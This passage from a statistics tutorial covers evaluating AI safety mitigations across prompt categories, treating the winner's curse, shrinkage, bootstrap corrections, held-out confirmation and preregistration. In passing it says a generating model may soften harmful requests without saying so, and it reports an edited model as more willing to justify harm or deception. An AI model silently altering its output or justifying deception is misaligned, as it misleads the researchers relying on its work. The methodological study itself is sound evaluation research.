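Selecting individual prompts creates a similar bias. A useless mitigation appears to help when a developer tests it only on prompts the model has already failed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Suppose that half of the prompts in a test get an unsafe answer 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. In a single run, the model answers 30% of all prompts unsafely. Five sixths of those failures come from the riskier half, so if the developer runs the failed prompts again with no mitigation, the expected unsafe rate is

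(1/6 × 10%) + (5/6 × 50%) ≈ 43%

A mitigation that did nothing would therefore appear to lower the unsafe rate on these prompts from 100% to 43%.

A stricter rule for collecting prompts doesn't solve the problem. If the developer kept only prompts that failed three times out of three, nearly all of them would come from the riskier half, but they would still fail only about 50% of the time in a new run. The false gain would be about 50 points.

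The remedy is to keep the list of prompts, discard the answers used to choose them, and collect fresh answers with and without the mitigation. If the mitigation does nothing, the unsafe rate will be 43% in both conditions. If it halves the risk on every prompt, the rate will fall from 43% to 22%, whereas the original comparison would have shown a fall from 100% to 22%. In the invented test, the first run produced 600 unsafe answers, so this requires 600 extra baseline answers.

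The fresh comparison is correct for prompts selected in this way, but it doesn't give the effect on all prompts. In this example, halving the risk prevents 22 unsafe answers per 100 selected prompts and 15 per 100 prompts overall.

The same mistake can happen with whole categories. Suppose there are 20 categories of 100 prompts each, and every prompt has a 30% chance of an unsafe answer. The highest unsafe rate among the categories in the first run will average about 39%. If a developer picks the category with that rate for a mitigation and reuses the first run as the baseline, a mitigation with no effect will appear to lower the rate by about 9 points.

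### Shrinking estimates towards the average

Fresh baseline answers don't remove the winner's curse from a search that has already ranked categories by their effects. The simplest correction that uses the same data is shrinkage, which moves every category's estimate towards the average and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compare it with other corrections for experiments in which someone picks the best of several treatments. Applied to prompt categories, their formula is

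corrected effect = α × measured effect + (1 − α) × average of all categories

α = V / (V + SE²)

where SE is the category's standard error and V is the variance of the true effects between categories. The researcher estimates V by taking the variance of the measured effects and subtracting the part that sampling noise would produce.

Suppose the 20 measured effects have a variance of 25, in squared points. Noise alone would produce about 4.33², or 18.75, so V is about 6.25 and α is 6.25/25, or 0.25. If the top category measured 13 points and the average was 5, the corrected effect is

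0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 5 = 7 points

If the measured effects had varied no more than expected from noise alone, V would be zero and every category's estimate would be the average, 5 points. This is the right answer when the mitigation works equally well in every category.

Researchers should shrink the estimates before ranking them, because shrinkage can change the order. With the same V and average, a measured effect of 15 points in a category of 50 prompts shrinks to 6.4, while one of 11 points in a category of 400 shrinks only to 8.4.

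The method works best when there are many categories and their true effects are spread evenly around the average. With few categories, the estimate of V is unreliable. Even with 20 categories and a true V of 6.25, the estimate would be zero in nearly a quarter of tests, and shrinkage would then erase real differences.

Shrinkage also does badly when a few categories differ sharply from the rest. In the arrangement with 18 effects of 8 points and two of −22, V is about 81. The two harmed categories have a squared standard error of about 41, so α is 0.66 and their estimates shrink to an average of −13, which understates the harm by 9 points. Shrinkage would also do little to correct the winner's curse among the other 18, because the two unusual categories make V large. The highest estimate among those 18 would average about 15 points and shrink only to 13.5, although the true effect is 8.

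### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

Another approach measures how much luck the search adds by running it many times on altered copies of the data. The standard version is the bootstrap, which creates each copy by drawing prompts at random from the original test with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. For a category search, the steps are:

1. Draw a new set of prompts from the original ones, the same size as the original.
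2. Recalculate the effect in every category and select the highest, using the same rule as in the original search.
3. Subtract that category's effect in the original data from its effect in the resample. The difference is the luck that helped it win this time.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the original top category's effect.

If prompts share templates, the researcher has to draw whole templates. The search in step 2 must also cover the whole candidate family.

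This correction removes only part of the bias when categories are tied. In the 20-category example, the top category leads the next one by about 2 points on average, purely by luck. The bootstrap treats that lead as real, so the category wins many resamples without much new luck, and the average in step 4 comes out too small. León and Anderson prove that, in large samples, the correction removes 1/√2 (about 71%) of the bias at an exact tie, however many candidates there are. In the example, it would remove 5.7 of the 8.1 points, leaving the top category with an average estimate of 7.4 instead of 5.

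Resampling fewer prompts removes more of the bias. Smaller resamples are noisier, so a lucky lead of a point or two has less effect on which category ranks first, and all the categories have an almost equal chance. The researcher then multiplies the average difference by √(m/N), where m is the size of the resample and N is the size of the original test, to return it to the scale of the original test. In the 20-category example, drawing 25 of each category's 100 prompts would remove about 89% of the bias. However, small resamples also hide modest real differences between categories, which can make the correction too large.

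### Measured bias on model leaderboards

Leaderboards rank language models by their average scores on a set of tasks, and choosing the model with the highest score creates the same bias as choosing the category with the largest effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 leaderboards and corrected them using resamples smaller than the full set of tasks. For a leaderboard with N tasks, each resample contained N^0.9 tasks, or 268 when N is 500.

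To test the correction, they split each leaderboard's tasks in half at random. They ranked the models on one half, corrected the scores using only that half, and checked the top model's score on the other half. They repeated this 200 times per leaderboard. The correction reduced the top model's average error by about 70%, from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. For the models in second to fifth place, it reduced the error by between 47% and 55%.

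Those are averages across leaderboards, and individual results varied. On an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, the top model's score was 7.8 points too high before correction and 3.2 points too high afterwards. On a test of customer service for a telecoms company, the score was off by only 0.2 points before correction and was 0.4 points too low afterwards.

Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 leaderboards based on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems. They set each simulated model's true score, so they could compare several corrections exactly. The last column is the square root of the average squared error, which reflects both bias and variability.

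| Correction | Average overstatement of the top score | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Standard bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Smaller resamples | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting in half | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The standard bootstrap removed 68% of the bias, close to the 71% that León and Anderson derive for ties. Repeated splitting removed nearly all of it, but its corrections varied more across simulated leaderboards, so its typical error was larger than with smaller resamples. Shrinkage removed only 22%, probably because the 173 models differ widely in ability, which makes V large, while the bias comes from close scores among the top models.

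On the real SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, two models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The order was also uncertain, since each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of resamples and the third-place model came first in 26%. A researcher ranking prompt categories could report how often each category comes first without any further resampling.

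The theory behind this correction assumes that models fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization and warn that the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect when real differences are about as large as the noise. They also know of no generally valid way to choose m.

### León and Anderson's correction for subgroup searches

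León and Anderson designed their correction for searches through many overlapping rules. The correction starts from the fixed list described earlier, which has up to 136 rules made from two features. The researcher can add cut points with a known meaning, such as a receptor level of zero in a cancer trial.

The method then screens each rule for consistency. It splits the group at random into two halves, calculates the effect in each half, and checks whether both effects exceed a threshold. It repeats the split many times and keeps the rule if, for example, 90% of the splits pass. León and Anderson show that nobody actually needs to do the splitting, because the share of splits that pass is approximately

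2Φ((measured effect − threshold) / SE) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Requiring 90% is the same as requiring the measured effect to be at least 1.645 standard errors above the threshold.

This formula shows that the screen gives little protection against the winner's curse. In a category of 100 prompts, with a threshold of zero, a measured effect of 7.1 points is enough to pass. If the true effect is 5 points everywhere, about six of the 20 categories will pass, and a top category that measures 13 points will pass in 99.7% of splits. Both halves come from the data that made the category stand out, and the luck that raised its average is usually spread across both, so their agreement is not a replication.

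León and Anderson measure the luck in the search with a faster calculation than the bootstrap. For every rule, they calculate how much each observation influences the group's effect. For the mean paired difference in a category of n prompts, a prompt's influence is its difference minus the category's mean, all divided by n. They then draw one random weight per observation, with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply each influence by its weight. The sum of these products within a group is that group's random change, or perturbation.

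Every rule uses the same weights in a given draw because categories such as "fiction" and "fiction over 200 words" share many prompts, so their estimated effects should rise and fall together. If each rule had its own weights, nearly identical categories would look far more independent than they are.

After each draw, the researcher applies the screen and the selection rule again to the perturbed effects and records the winner's perturbation. The average of these perturbations over thousands of draws estimates the overstatement, and the researcher subtracts it from the original result. The draws must cover the whole list of rules, because a correction based only on the rules that passed the original screen would miss the luck that helped them pass.

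The same draws also give a confidence interval. For each observation, the method computes the covariance across draws between the observation's weight and the size of the correction. The sum of the squared covariances, with a small adjustment for the limited number of draws, estimates the variance of the corrected estimate. The interval extends 1.96 times the square root of that variance on either side of the corrected estimate. Unlike the usual interval, it accounts for the possibility that a different category might have won. When one category wins almost every draw, the variance estimate is about four times too large, so the interval is about twice as wide as necessary.

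### Selecting on the effect that will be reported

The correction works only if the search selects categories by the same measure of effect that the researcher reports. Suppose a search ranks 20 categories by a harm score from 0 to 10, but the researcher reports the change in the share of unsafe answers. If all the categories have equal true effects and the errors in the two measures have a correlation of 0.5, the selected category's reported effect will be too high by about 4 points, compared with 8 if the search had ranked categories by the change in the share of unsafe answers. A correction that assumed the second kind of ranking would subtract too much.

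The same mismatch arises with causal forests, which rank groups by predicted effects. Techniques that reduce overfitting in a forest's predictions do not help, because the bias comes from taking the highest of many results. This is why León and Anderson use forests only to propose groups, and rank those groups by the measured effect. The correction then holds only for the list of groups the forest proposed.

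### How well the correction works in trials

León and Anderson tested the method on simulated trials with a group of patients for whom the treatment made no difference. They measured effects with the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events such as relapses occur with and without the treatment. A value above 1 indicates harm. Without correction, three search methods overstated the hazard ratio by 57% to 63% on average. After correction, the average error was between −10% and +7%.

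In another simulation, the treatment helped the group, with a true hazard ratio of 0.75. The search reported a group only if it seemed harmed, and the average uncorrected ratio was 1.59 in trials of 500 patients. Doctors relying on that estimate would have withheld a treatment that worked. The correction reduced the overstatement from 111% to about 18%, which implies a ratio of about 0.89.

Correcting the effect estimate doesn't prevent false positives. In the simulation with no true effect, the three methods found a harmed group in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials, because León and Anderson had deliberately set permissive thresholds. They recommend estimating this false-alarm rate by simulation and publishing it with the corrected effect.

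The size of the correction can also depend heavily on how a researcher calculates it. In a breast cancer trial, the search selected patients whose tumours had no measurable oestrogen receptors and were at most 35 millimetres across. The corrected hazard ratio was 1.44 with the fast method and 1.94 with a full bootstrap, although in theory the two should agree in large samples when the list of rules is fixed. They may differ because the full bootstrap recalculates the cut points in each resample. The fast method took less than half a second and the bootstrap took between one and ten minutes, but speed matters less for prompts because a category's mean paired difference is quick to recalculate.

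### Conditioning on which category won

In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey instead estimate the winner's true effect given that it won. If the top category measured 13 points and the next one 11, the top category could have won only with a measured effect above 11. Under the method, as Berman and colleagues describe it, the top category's possible results therefore follow a normal distribution cut off below 11. The corrected estimate is the true effect for which 13 would be the median of that cut-off distribution.

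With a standard error of 4.33 points and no prompts shared between the categories, the corrected estimate is about 8 points. If the second category's measured effect had been 8 points instead of 11, the corrected estimate would be 12, because luck is less likely to explain a larger lead.

The corrected 95% intervals are wider than the usual uncorrected interval, which runs from 4.5 to 21.5. With the second category at 8 points, the corrected interval runs from about −2 to 21. With the second category at 11, it runs from about −22 to 21. When two categories are nearly tied, the winner's measured effect lies close to the cut-off whatever its true effect is, so it provides little information about the true effect.

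Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose a hybrid method. It first calculates an interval for every category, making the intervals wide enough that, with high probability, they all contain their true effects. It then uses these intervals to limit the conditional interval. If that probability were 99.5%, the lower end in the example could not fall below about −3 points. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid was more stable than resampling but tended to give wider intervals than necessary.

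León and Anderson point out that a conditional interval is valid separately for each category the search might have selected, while theirs is valid on average over those categories. This weaker requirement allows their interval to be shorter.

### Matching the correction to the purpose

Berman and colleagues argue that the right correction depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose the top category has a measured effect of 13 points but a true effect of 6, while the largest true effect in any category is 9. The measured effect is 7 points above the top category's true effect and 4 points above the largest true effect. The 3-point difference is the regret, which is what a developer loses by choosing the wrong category. A researcher making a claim about a named category should try to remove the 7-point error. A developer who can use the mitigation in only one category cares more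 about the regret.

The researchers compared the corrections in simulated experiments, including a set designed to resemble those on Optimizely, a commercial platform for testing versions of websites. These had several options with a mixture of small effects and no effect, which makes them a reasonable model for prompt categories. Different methods did best for different purposes:

| Purpose | Best method in the platform simulation |
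|---|---|
| An estimate for the chosen option that is right on average | Cross-fitting |
| The smallest typical error | Shrinkage |
| An interval that contains the true value as often as it should | Adaptive empirical likelihood |
| Choosing the best option | No correction |

Adaptive empirical likelihood builds an interval without assuming a normal distribution and uses a stricter cut-off when the leading options are too close to separate. It is the researchers' own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

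Cross-fitting selects the best option on one half of the data and estimates its effect on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When several categories are nearly tied, the halves may pick different ones, so the method doesn't suit a claim about a named category. With 20 categories of equal effect, the halves would pick the same one only 5% of the time, and the average would usually mix the effects of two categories. Cross-fitted intervals also contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

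In simpler simulations with two options, Berman and colleagues found that correction was unnecessary when the true difference was at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is about 35 points between two categories in the invented test. When the options were nearly equal, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates. For differences in between, bootstrap corrections also did well, but the results depended considerably on settings such as resample size.

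Removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable, so a corrected result may no longer show clearly that the mitigation works, even when it does. Setting data aside also makes it harder to pick the right category. Suppose two categories of 100 prompts each have true effects of 10 and 5 points. A researcher who compares them using all the prompts will pick the worse one 21% of the time. Using only half of the prompts raises that to 28%. A developer who only has to choose a category should therefore rank the effects using all the data.

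## Confirming a category finding on fresh prompts

Corrections for selection estimate how much of a search result is due to luck. A researcher can avoid the luck introduced by selection by measuring the category's effect on newly collected prompts, which could show that the finding doesn't hold.

### The steps in order

Honest trees find their groups in one part of the data and estimate the effects in another. The same idea works for any kind of search, provided the researcher also decides beforehand what will count as success:

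1. Before looking at any outcome, divide the prompts at random into a discovery set and a confirmation set, which stays out of the search. Keep all variants of a template on the same side, including translations and rewordings.
2. Search the discovery set by any method, as often as necessary.
3. Choose the category to confirm and freeze the plan: the rule that defines the category, the outcome, the judge, the expected direction and the threshold for success.
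4. Run the test once on the confirmation set and report the result, whatever it is.

If a language model decides which prompts belong to the category, the plan must fix that model's version and instructions as part of the category rule, and must fix the same details for the judge. A frozen plan might include the prediction that, on requests for fiction, the mitigation will lower the share of answers the judge labels unsafe, and the requirement that only a reduction with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 will count as confirmation.

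Measuring the effect again on fresh prompts removes the winner's curse because the random error in the confirmation set is independent of the error that helped the category get selected, so it averages zero whichever category was selected. In the earlier example of 20 categories with a true effect of 5 points each, the selected category's measured effect averages 13 points in the discovery set and 5 in the confirmation set.

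For the same reason, the researcher only has to correct for the number of categories tested on the confirmation set. Someone who searches thousands of categories and tests three of them on the confirmation set needs a correction for three tests.

If a researcher holds out half of the hypothetical test, a category of 100 prompts has only about 50 left for confirmation, which gives just a 13% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. Collecting new prompts only in the chosen category avoids this loss of data.

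### How many prompts to collect

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level, the number of prompts needed in the category is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect²

where the variance is that of the paired differences. With the invented test's variance of 0.1875, a true effect of 5 points (0.05) requires about 590 prompts. The discovery set, however, showed 13 points, and a researcher who believed that figure would collect far too few:

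| Effect used for planning | Prompts collected | Chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points (as measured in the search) | 87 | 19% |
| 7 points (after shrinkage) | 300 | 52% |
| 5 points | 589 | 80% |

With 87 prompts, only an estimate above 9.1 points can be statistically significant, so even a successful confirmation would overstate a true effect of 5 points by at least 4 points.

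Since nobody knows the true effect, it is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision. If a developer would use the mitigation for a gain as small as 3 points, the test needs about 1,640 prompts. All these figures assume independent prompts, so a test whose prompts share templates needs more.

They also apply only to the claim that the mitigation works in the category. Testing whether it works better there than elsewhere also requires fresh prompts from outside the category. For a 5-point difference, drawing half of the prompts from the category reduces the total number of prompts needed from the roughly 12,400 calculated earlier to about 2,360.

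### When a confirmation fails

A nonsignificant result can mean that the effect is small or that the test used too few prompts to detect it. Suppose the fresh prompts show an effect of 1 point. With 589 prompts, the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5 points, which rules out the original estimate of 13 points and makes an effect of 5 unlikely. With 87 prompts, the interval runs from −8 to 10 points. The original estimate still looks wrong, but the mitigation could easily have a useful effect.

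A small test can even show an effect in the wrong direction. If the true effect is 5 points, a test with 87 prompts will show a negative effect about 14% of the time. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a manual for judging subgroup claims in medicine, warn that many trials are underpowered and that some will show an effect in the opposite direction by chance.

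The estimate from the fresh prompts should be reported on its own, even if it is disappointing, because pooling it with the discovery data brings back part of the bias. For example, if the estimated effect is 13 points on 100 discovery prompts and 5 points on 589 fresh ones, the pooled estimate is 6.2 points.

Rerunning the discovery prompts can help explain a failure to confirm the finding. If the effect has disappeared on those prompts too, the model or the judge may have changed since the search. If it persists only on the discovery prompts, either they showed the effect by chance or the new prompts differ in a way that affects the result.

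A researcher who redefines the category after seeing the confirmation results is exploring again and needs a new confirmation set. Even with a new set each time, a mitigation that does nothing will eventually pass by luck if the researcher keeps trying, so the report should list every attempt.

### What counts as fresh

Researchers use the word "fresh" for several kinds of data, and they support different claims.

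| What is new | What a success supports |
|---|---|
| Answers to the old prompts | The mitigation works on these particular prompts |
| Prompts from the same source | It works on the category as this source represents it |
| Prompts from another author or generator | The effect doesn't depend on one writer's habits |
| Another benchmark | It also survives different ways of choosing and defining prompts |
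| Real traffic | It works on what people currently send |
| Another model | The finding extends beyond the first model |

Collecting new answers to the old prompts is the weakest kind of confirmation because it removes only the luck in the answers. Suppose half of the variance in the invented test comes from the answers and half from which prompts were included. The winning category's measured effect was 13 points, 8 above its true effect of 5, and a rerun would average about 9. That is a correct estimate for those 100 prompts, but it is still about 4 points too high for the category as a whole.

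Prompts from the same source, such as a random half of the original set, remove both kinds of luck but share the source's peculiarities. If one person wrote all the fiction requests and often opened with "Write a scene in which", the mitigation's effect may depend on that phrase. Prompts by another author or from another benchmark would test this. If the finding doesn't replicate on another benchmark, though, the result is harder to interpret, because that benchmark may define the category differently or contain requests that the model already refuses.

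Real traffic is the most relevant to deployment, but it often takes the most work to test. Suppose 2% of the real messages in a category get an unsafe answer and the mitigation lowers this to 1%, with 1.5% of the answers changing from unsafe to safe and 0.5% from safe to unsafe. Detecting that change takes about 1,560 messages in the category. If one message in a thousand belongs to the category, the researcher has to sort through about 1.6 million messages to find enough.

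Testing another model checks a different claim than the other rows do. In Gringras's study of scaffolds, the same change made one model far more sycophantic and another far less so, and both results were probably real, so a category finding that fails on a second model may still be true of the first.

A team that confirms its own finding on held-out prompts has not yet replicated or reproduced it, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) define those terms in *Reproducibility*. They call a result replicable if an independent group obtains it with the same experimental setup, and reproducible if an independent group obtains it with a modified method or different data. They note that researchers disagree about these terms.

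### Prompts written by a language model

Asking a language model for 590 fiction requests is the quickest way to get a confirmation set, but it can go wrong in several ways.

Many of the prompts may be rewordings of the same ideas. If the model produced ten wordings of each of 59 ideas, and the paired differences within an idea had a correlation of 0.5, the 590 prompts would carry as much information as about 107 independent ones. Some of the ideas may also be copies of well-known test prompts, including those in the discovery set.

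Prompts generated from the category's description tend to be obvious examples. Real requests for fiction may mention the story only in passing, and the mitigation may behave differently on them. Generated prompts are also usually tidy, so a confirmation that relies on them could miss problems such as the perplexity filter's frequent refusals of ordinary user messages.

Safety training can distort the set further, because a generator may refuse to write harmful requests or make them milder without saying so. If the unmitigated model then answers nearly all of them safely, the mitigation has little left to prevent, and a real effect may seem to disappear. Prompts meant to be safe may also turn out to be harmful, as one of the benign counterparts did in the study by Chowdhury and colleagues.

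A researcher can reduce these problems by using several generators, removing near-duplicates, and asking people who don't know the expected result to judge whether each prompt in a sample fits the category and whether anyone would plausibly send it. The researcher can also compare the unsafe rate without the mitigation in the discovery set and the new set. If it was 30% in the first and is 5% in the second, the two sets do not represent the same kind of prompt. Reporting results separately for even a modest number of prompts written by people would show whether the generated prompts produce similar results.

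### An automated search with held-out tests

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that splits prompts as part of its search. The program compares a model with a changed version of it and describes in words how their answers differ.

The program sorts prompts into clusters of similar meaning and collects answers to every prompt from both models. It then divides each cluster's prompts into two parts, keeping all answers to the same prompt together. A strong language model, GPT-5, reads 20 of each model's answers from the first part and writes one hypothesis about how they differ. Each cluster has only one hypothesis, so the number of tests is known.

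The researchers test each hypothesis on the second part of the cluster. Another language model, the discriminator, receives the hypothesis and a single held-out prompt with its answer, but no label showing which model wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The researchers summarize the ratings with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of ratings, gives a p-value for each hypothesis, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate.

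The smallest AUC that can be significant is roughly

0.5 + z / √(3N)

where N is the number of ratings and z depends on the threshold (1.645 for a single one-sided test at 5%). With 135 hypotheses and the strictest threshold that might apply, 120 ratings require an AUC of about 0.68 and 400 ratings require about 0.60. The cost averaged about 9 cents per hypothesis.

To test whether the program could find a known difference, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone interested in acquiring power or a believer in Hinduism. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, and looked for the persona using the 35 clusters of prompts about other traits. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the held-out test, with a mean AUC of 0.94. A separate judge found that in every run at least one hypothesis described the injected persona,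 and that 65% of the clusters led to a matching description.

The claim of recovery in every run is weak, since one match among 35 is enough. The rate per cluster is more informative. It ranged from 88% for a wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to. What counts as a match is also uncertain. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, two of the researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time, while one agreed with the judge 83% of the time and the other 77%.

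They then examined three real changes to models. They trained a Llama model on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning distillation), altered ten facts in another by changing its weights directly (knowledge editing), and trained a third to forget Harry Potter (unlearning). The prompts came from Persona (statements about traits and opinions), BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences) and TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

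| Change | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) | Ratings per hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 120 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 200 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 400 |

The distilled model kept to the point more, rejected harm more consistently, and more often described itself as an AI that people should supervise. The edited model drifted into unrelated material about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the ten edits had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question. A conventional test comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change in this model. The unlearned model left more sentences unfinished and made more factual mistakes, but this was clear only on the BOLD prompts, and testing on Persona alone would have found no side effects.

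The counts don't measure how large each change was, because the number of ratings differed. Knowledge editing may have more findings than distillation on BOLD partly because each of its hypotheses had 200 ratings instead of 120. The unlearned model's low counts are more convincing because it had the most ratings.

Pope and colleagues also point out that a hypothesis can pass without every part of it being true, because the descriptions often combine several differences. A description that mentions both step-by-step reasoning and less harmful advice could pass because of the reasoning difference alone. The report that the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception comes from a summary of many such hypotheses, and the researchers did not test the summary's themes separately. It should be checked with a direct test for unsafe answers before anyone relies on it.

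The number of hypotheses that passed also depended on the discriminator. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 passed per set of prompts with the main discriminator, compared with 14 and 17 with two alternatives. The held-out tests are fair to each hypothesis, but averaging only the hypotheses that passed reintroduces selection bias. In the unlearning study, those that passed had mean AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.59, whereas the average over all hypotheses in the comparison of discriminators was 0.50.

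To apply the same design to a mitigation, a researcher would keep the clusters, the split and the correction, but test the paired difference in unsafe answers instead of whether a discriminator can tell the models apart.

### Registering the plan

A frozen plan is more convincing if other people can see when the researcher froze it. Preregistration means depositing the plan in a public, dated registry before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for experiments that study how language models behave. For the confirmation of a category finding, the main entries would be:

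- the exact version of the model, the date of access, and settings such as temperature and the limit on answer length
- the full text of the mitigation and of every prompt, or the procedure for generating the prompts
- the judge's version and instructions, and the treatment of refusals, malformed answers and failed requests
- the category rule, sample size, statistical test and decision rule
- the history of the search, including the prompts, models and categories already tried

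Vaccaro shows why such detail is needed by simulating anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. She created 2,430 versions of the experiment by varying the model, system prompt, questions, treatment of outliers and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so someone who ran many versions and published only one could have supported almost any conclusion.

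Vaccaro argues that preregistration need not hamper exploration, because researchers can still explore freely and report what they find, as long as they label it as exploration. This matters because some important discoveries about models came from unplanned tinkering. In a category search, the split makes such exploration easy. The plan doesn't restrict what researchers do with the discovery set, and they can run a registered test later on any surprising category they find there.

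Horton and co-authors, whom Vaccaro cites, doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap, fast experiments make the problem worse, because a researcher can quietly try many versions until one works. But they also make it easy to run the confirmation first and register it afterwards. The template asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest researcher could sign anyway. It would be safer to have someone else write the confirmation prompts and release them only after registration.

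Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration caused more stress and made projects longer, but recommended it overall. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the kinds of study researchers choose to register.

### How subgroup claims fare in medicine

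Medical researchers have made subgroup claims for decades but have rarely retested them. A survey published in 2017 examined 64 trials with 117 such claims in their abstracts. Only 46 of the claims were supported by a significant interaction test. Of these, 13 came from prespecified analyses and one was corrected for multiple tests. Researchers had tried to corroborate only five of the 46, using later trials or meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, and they found no significant subgroup effect in any of the five.

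Even if 45% of such claims could be corroborated, all five attempts would fail about one time in 20. Some of the attempts may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The survey is stronger evidence that retesting is rare than that subgroup claims are nearly always false.

Schandelmaier and colleagues describe the first large trial of aspirin for people who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women, so for many years doctors withheld it from women with such conditions. Later studies did not find the difference. In another trial, investigators tested more than 20 patient characteristics without correcting for multiple tests and concluded that surgery on a narrowed neck artery helped less when patients took only a low dose of aspirin. A later trial assigned the dose at random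 and found the opposite.

Most claims will never get a second test, so they have to be judged from the first study. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) presents a checklist for this, ICEMAN, with five main questions for a single trial. The table applies them to a prompt category that a researcher found by searching 20 features without correcting for multiple comparisons, and then to the same category after a registered confirmation that compared it with other prompts.

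| Question | After the search | After confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | No | Yes |
| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | No | Some, from the discovery set |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Perhaps, before allowing for the search | Depends on the fresh result |
| Did they test few features or correct for the number? | No | Yes, only one |
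| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Depends on the rule | Yes, if they can justify the cut-off |

The interaction test is rated by its p-value, with thresholds at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, and only a result at or below 0.005 gets the top rating. A study that tested more than ten features without correction gets the worst rating for number of features. Two worst ratings usually limit the overall verdict to "low credibility", which corresponds to a 25% to 50% chance that the difference is real. The category in the table would get the worst rating for both direction and number of features, however small its p-value.

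*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* applied the checklist to 379 published cancer trials with more than 330,000 participants in total. Most of the trials' claims of a difference between subgroups had low or very low credibility.

Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary and that their questions may not cover everything relevant to subgroups found by algorithms. They also don't know whether claims with high ratings hold up more often, because so few have been retested. Researchers who work with language models could supply that evidence with fairly little effort by rating category findings before testing them on fresh prompts.

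### Testing a rule for where to use the mitigation

A developer may want to turn category findings into a rule, such as "apply the mitigation only in these categories". Confirming each category separately doesn't show that the rule works, because the rule's benefit also depends on how common the categories are and how accurately the system recognizes them.

In one version of the invented test, the mitigation prevents 8 unsafe answers per 100 prompts in 18 categories but adds 22 per 100 in the other two. Using it everywhere prevents a net 5 per 100. Switching it off in the two harmed categories would raise this to 7.2 if the system sorted every prompt correctly. If the classifier instead misses 20% of the prompts in the harmed categories and wrongly switches the mitigation off for 10% of the others, the figure falls to about 6.0, which removes more than half of the gain over using the mitigation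 everywhere.

Selection can also make a harmful rule look good. Suppose the mitigation truly prevents 5 unsafe answers per 100 prompts in all 20 categories, and the developer switches it off wherever the measured effect is negative. Chance will produce two or three such categories. The rule will seem to prevent 5.3 unsafe answers per 100 on the original prompts, slightly more than using the mitigation everywhere, but it will prevent only about 4.4 on new prompts.

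The developer should freeze the whole rule for when to apply the mitigation, including the classifier, and test it on fresh prompts drawn from the full range of expected use. For each prompt, the developer should generate one answer with the mitigation and one without it, then count the first if the rule switches the mitigation on and the second if it doesn't. The developer can then compare the total with the totals from using the mitigation everywhere and from not using it at all, and should make the same comparison for refusals of safe requests.

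With perfect sorting, detecting the rule's advantage over universal use would take about 740 prompts. With the imperfect classifier, the advantage shrinks to about 1 point, and detecting it would take about 3,700. A developer who can't run a test of that size has little evidence that the rule is better than universal use.

Even a large test on ordinary prompts can miss ways to get around a targeted rule. If the mitigation is off for fiction, people who want unsafe answers may start phrasing their requests as stories. The fresh prompts should include some written by testers who know the rule and are trying to evade it.

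## What happens when the held-out prompts are used again and again

A confirmation test is convincing because nobody has used its prompts before. But researchers often revise a mitigation after seeing a result and then test the new version on the same held-out prompts. Each result can influence the next revision, so the held-out prompts gradually become part of the search.

### How a held-out set wears out

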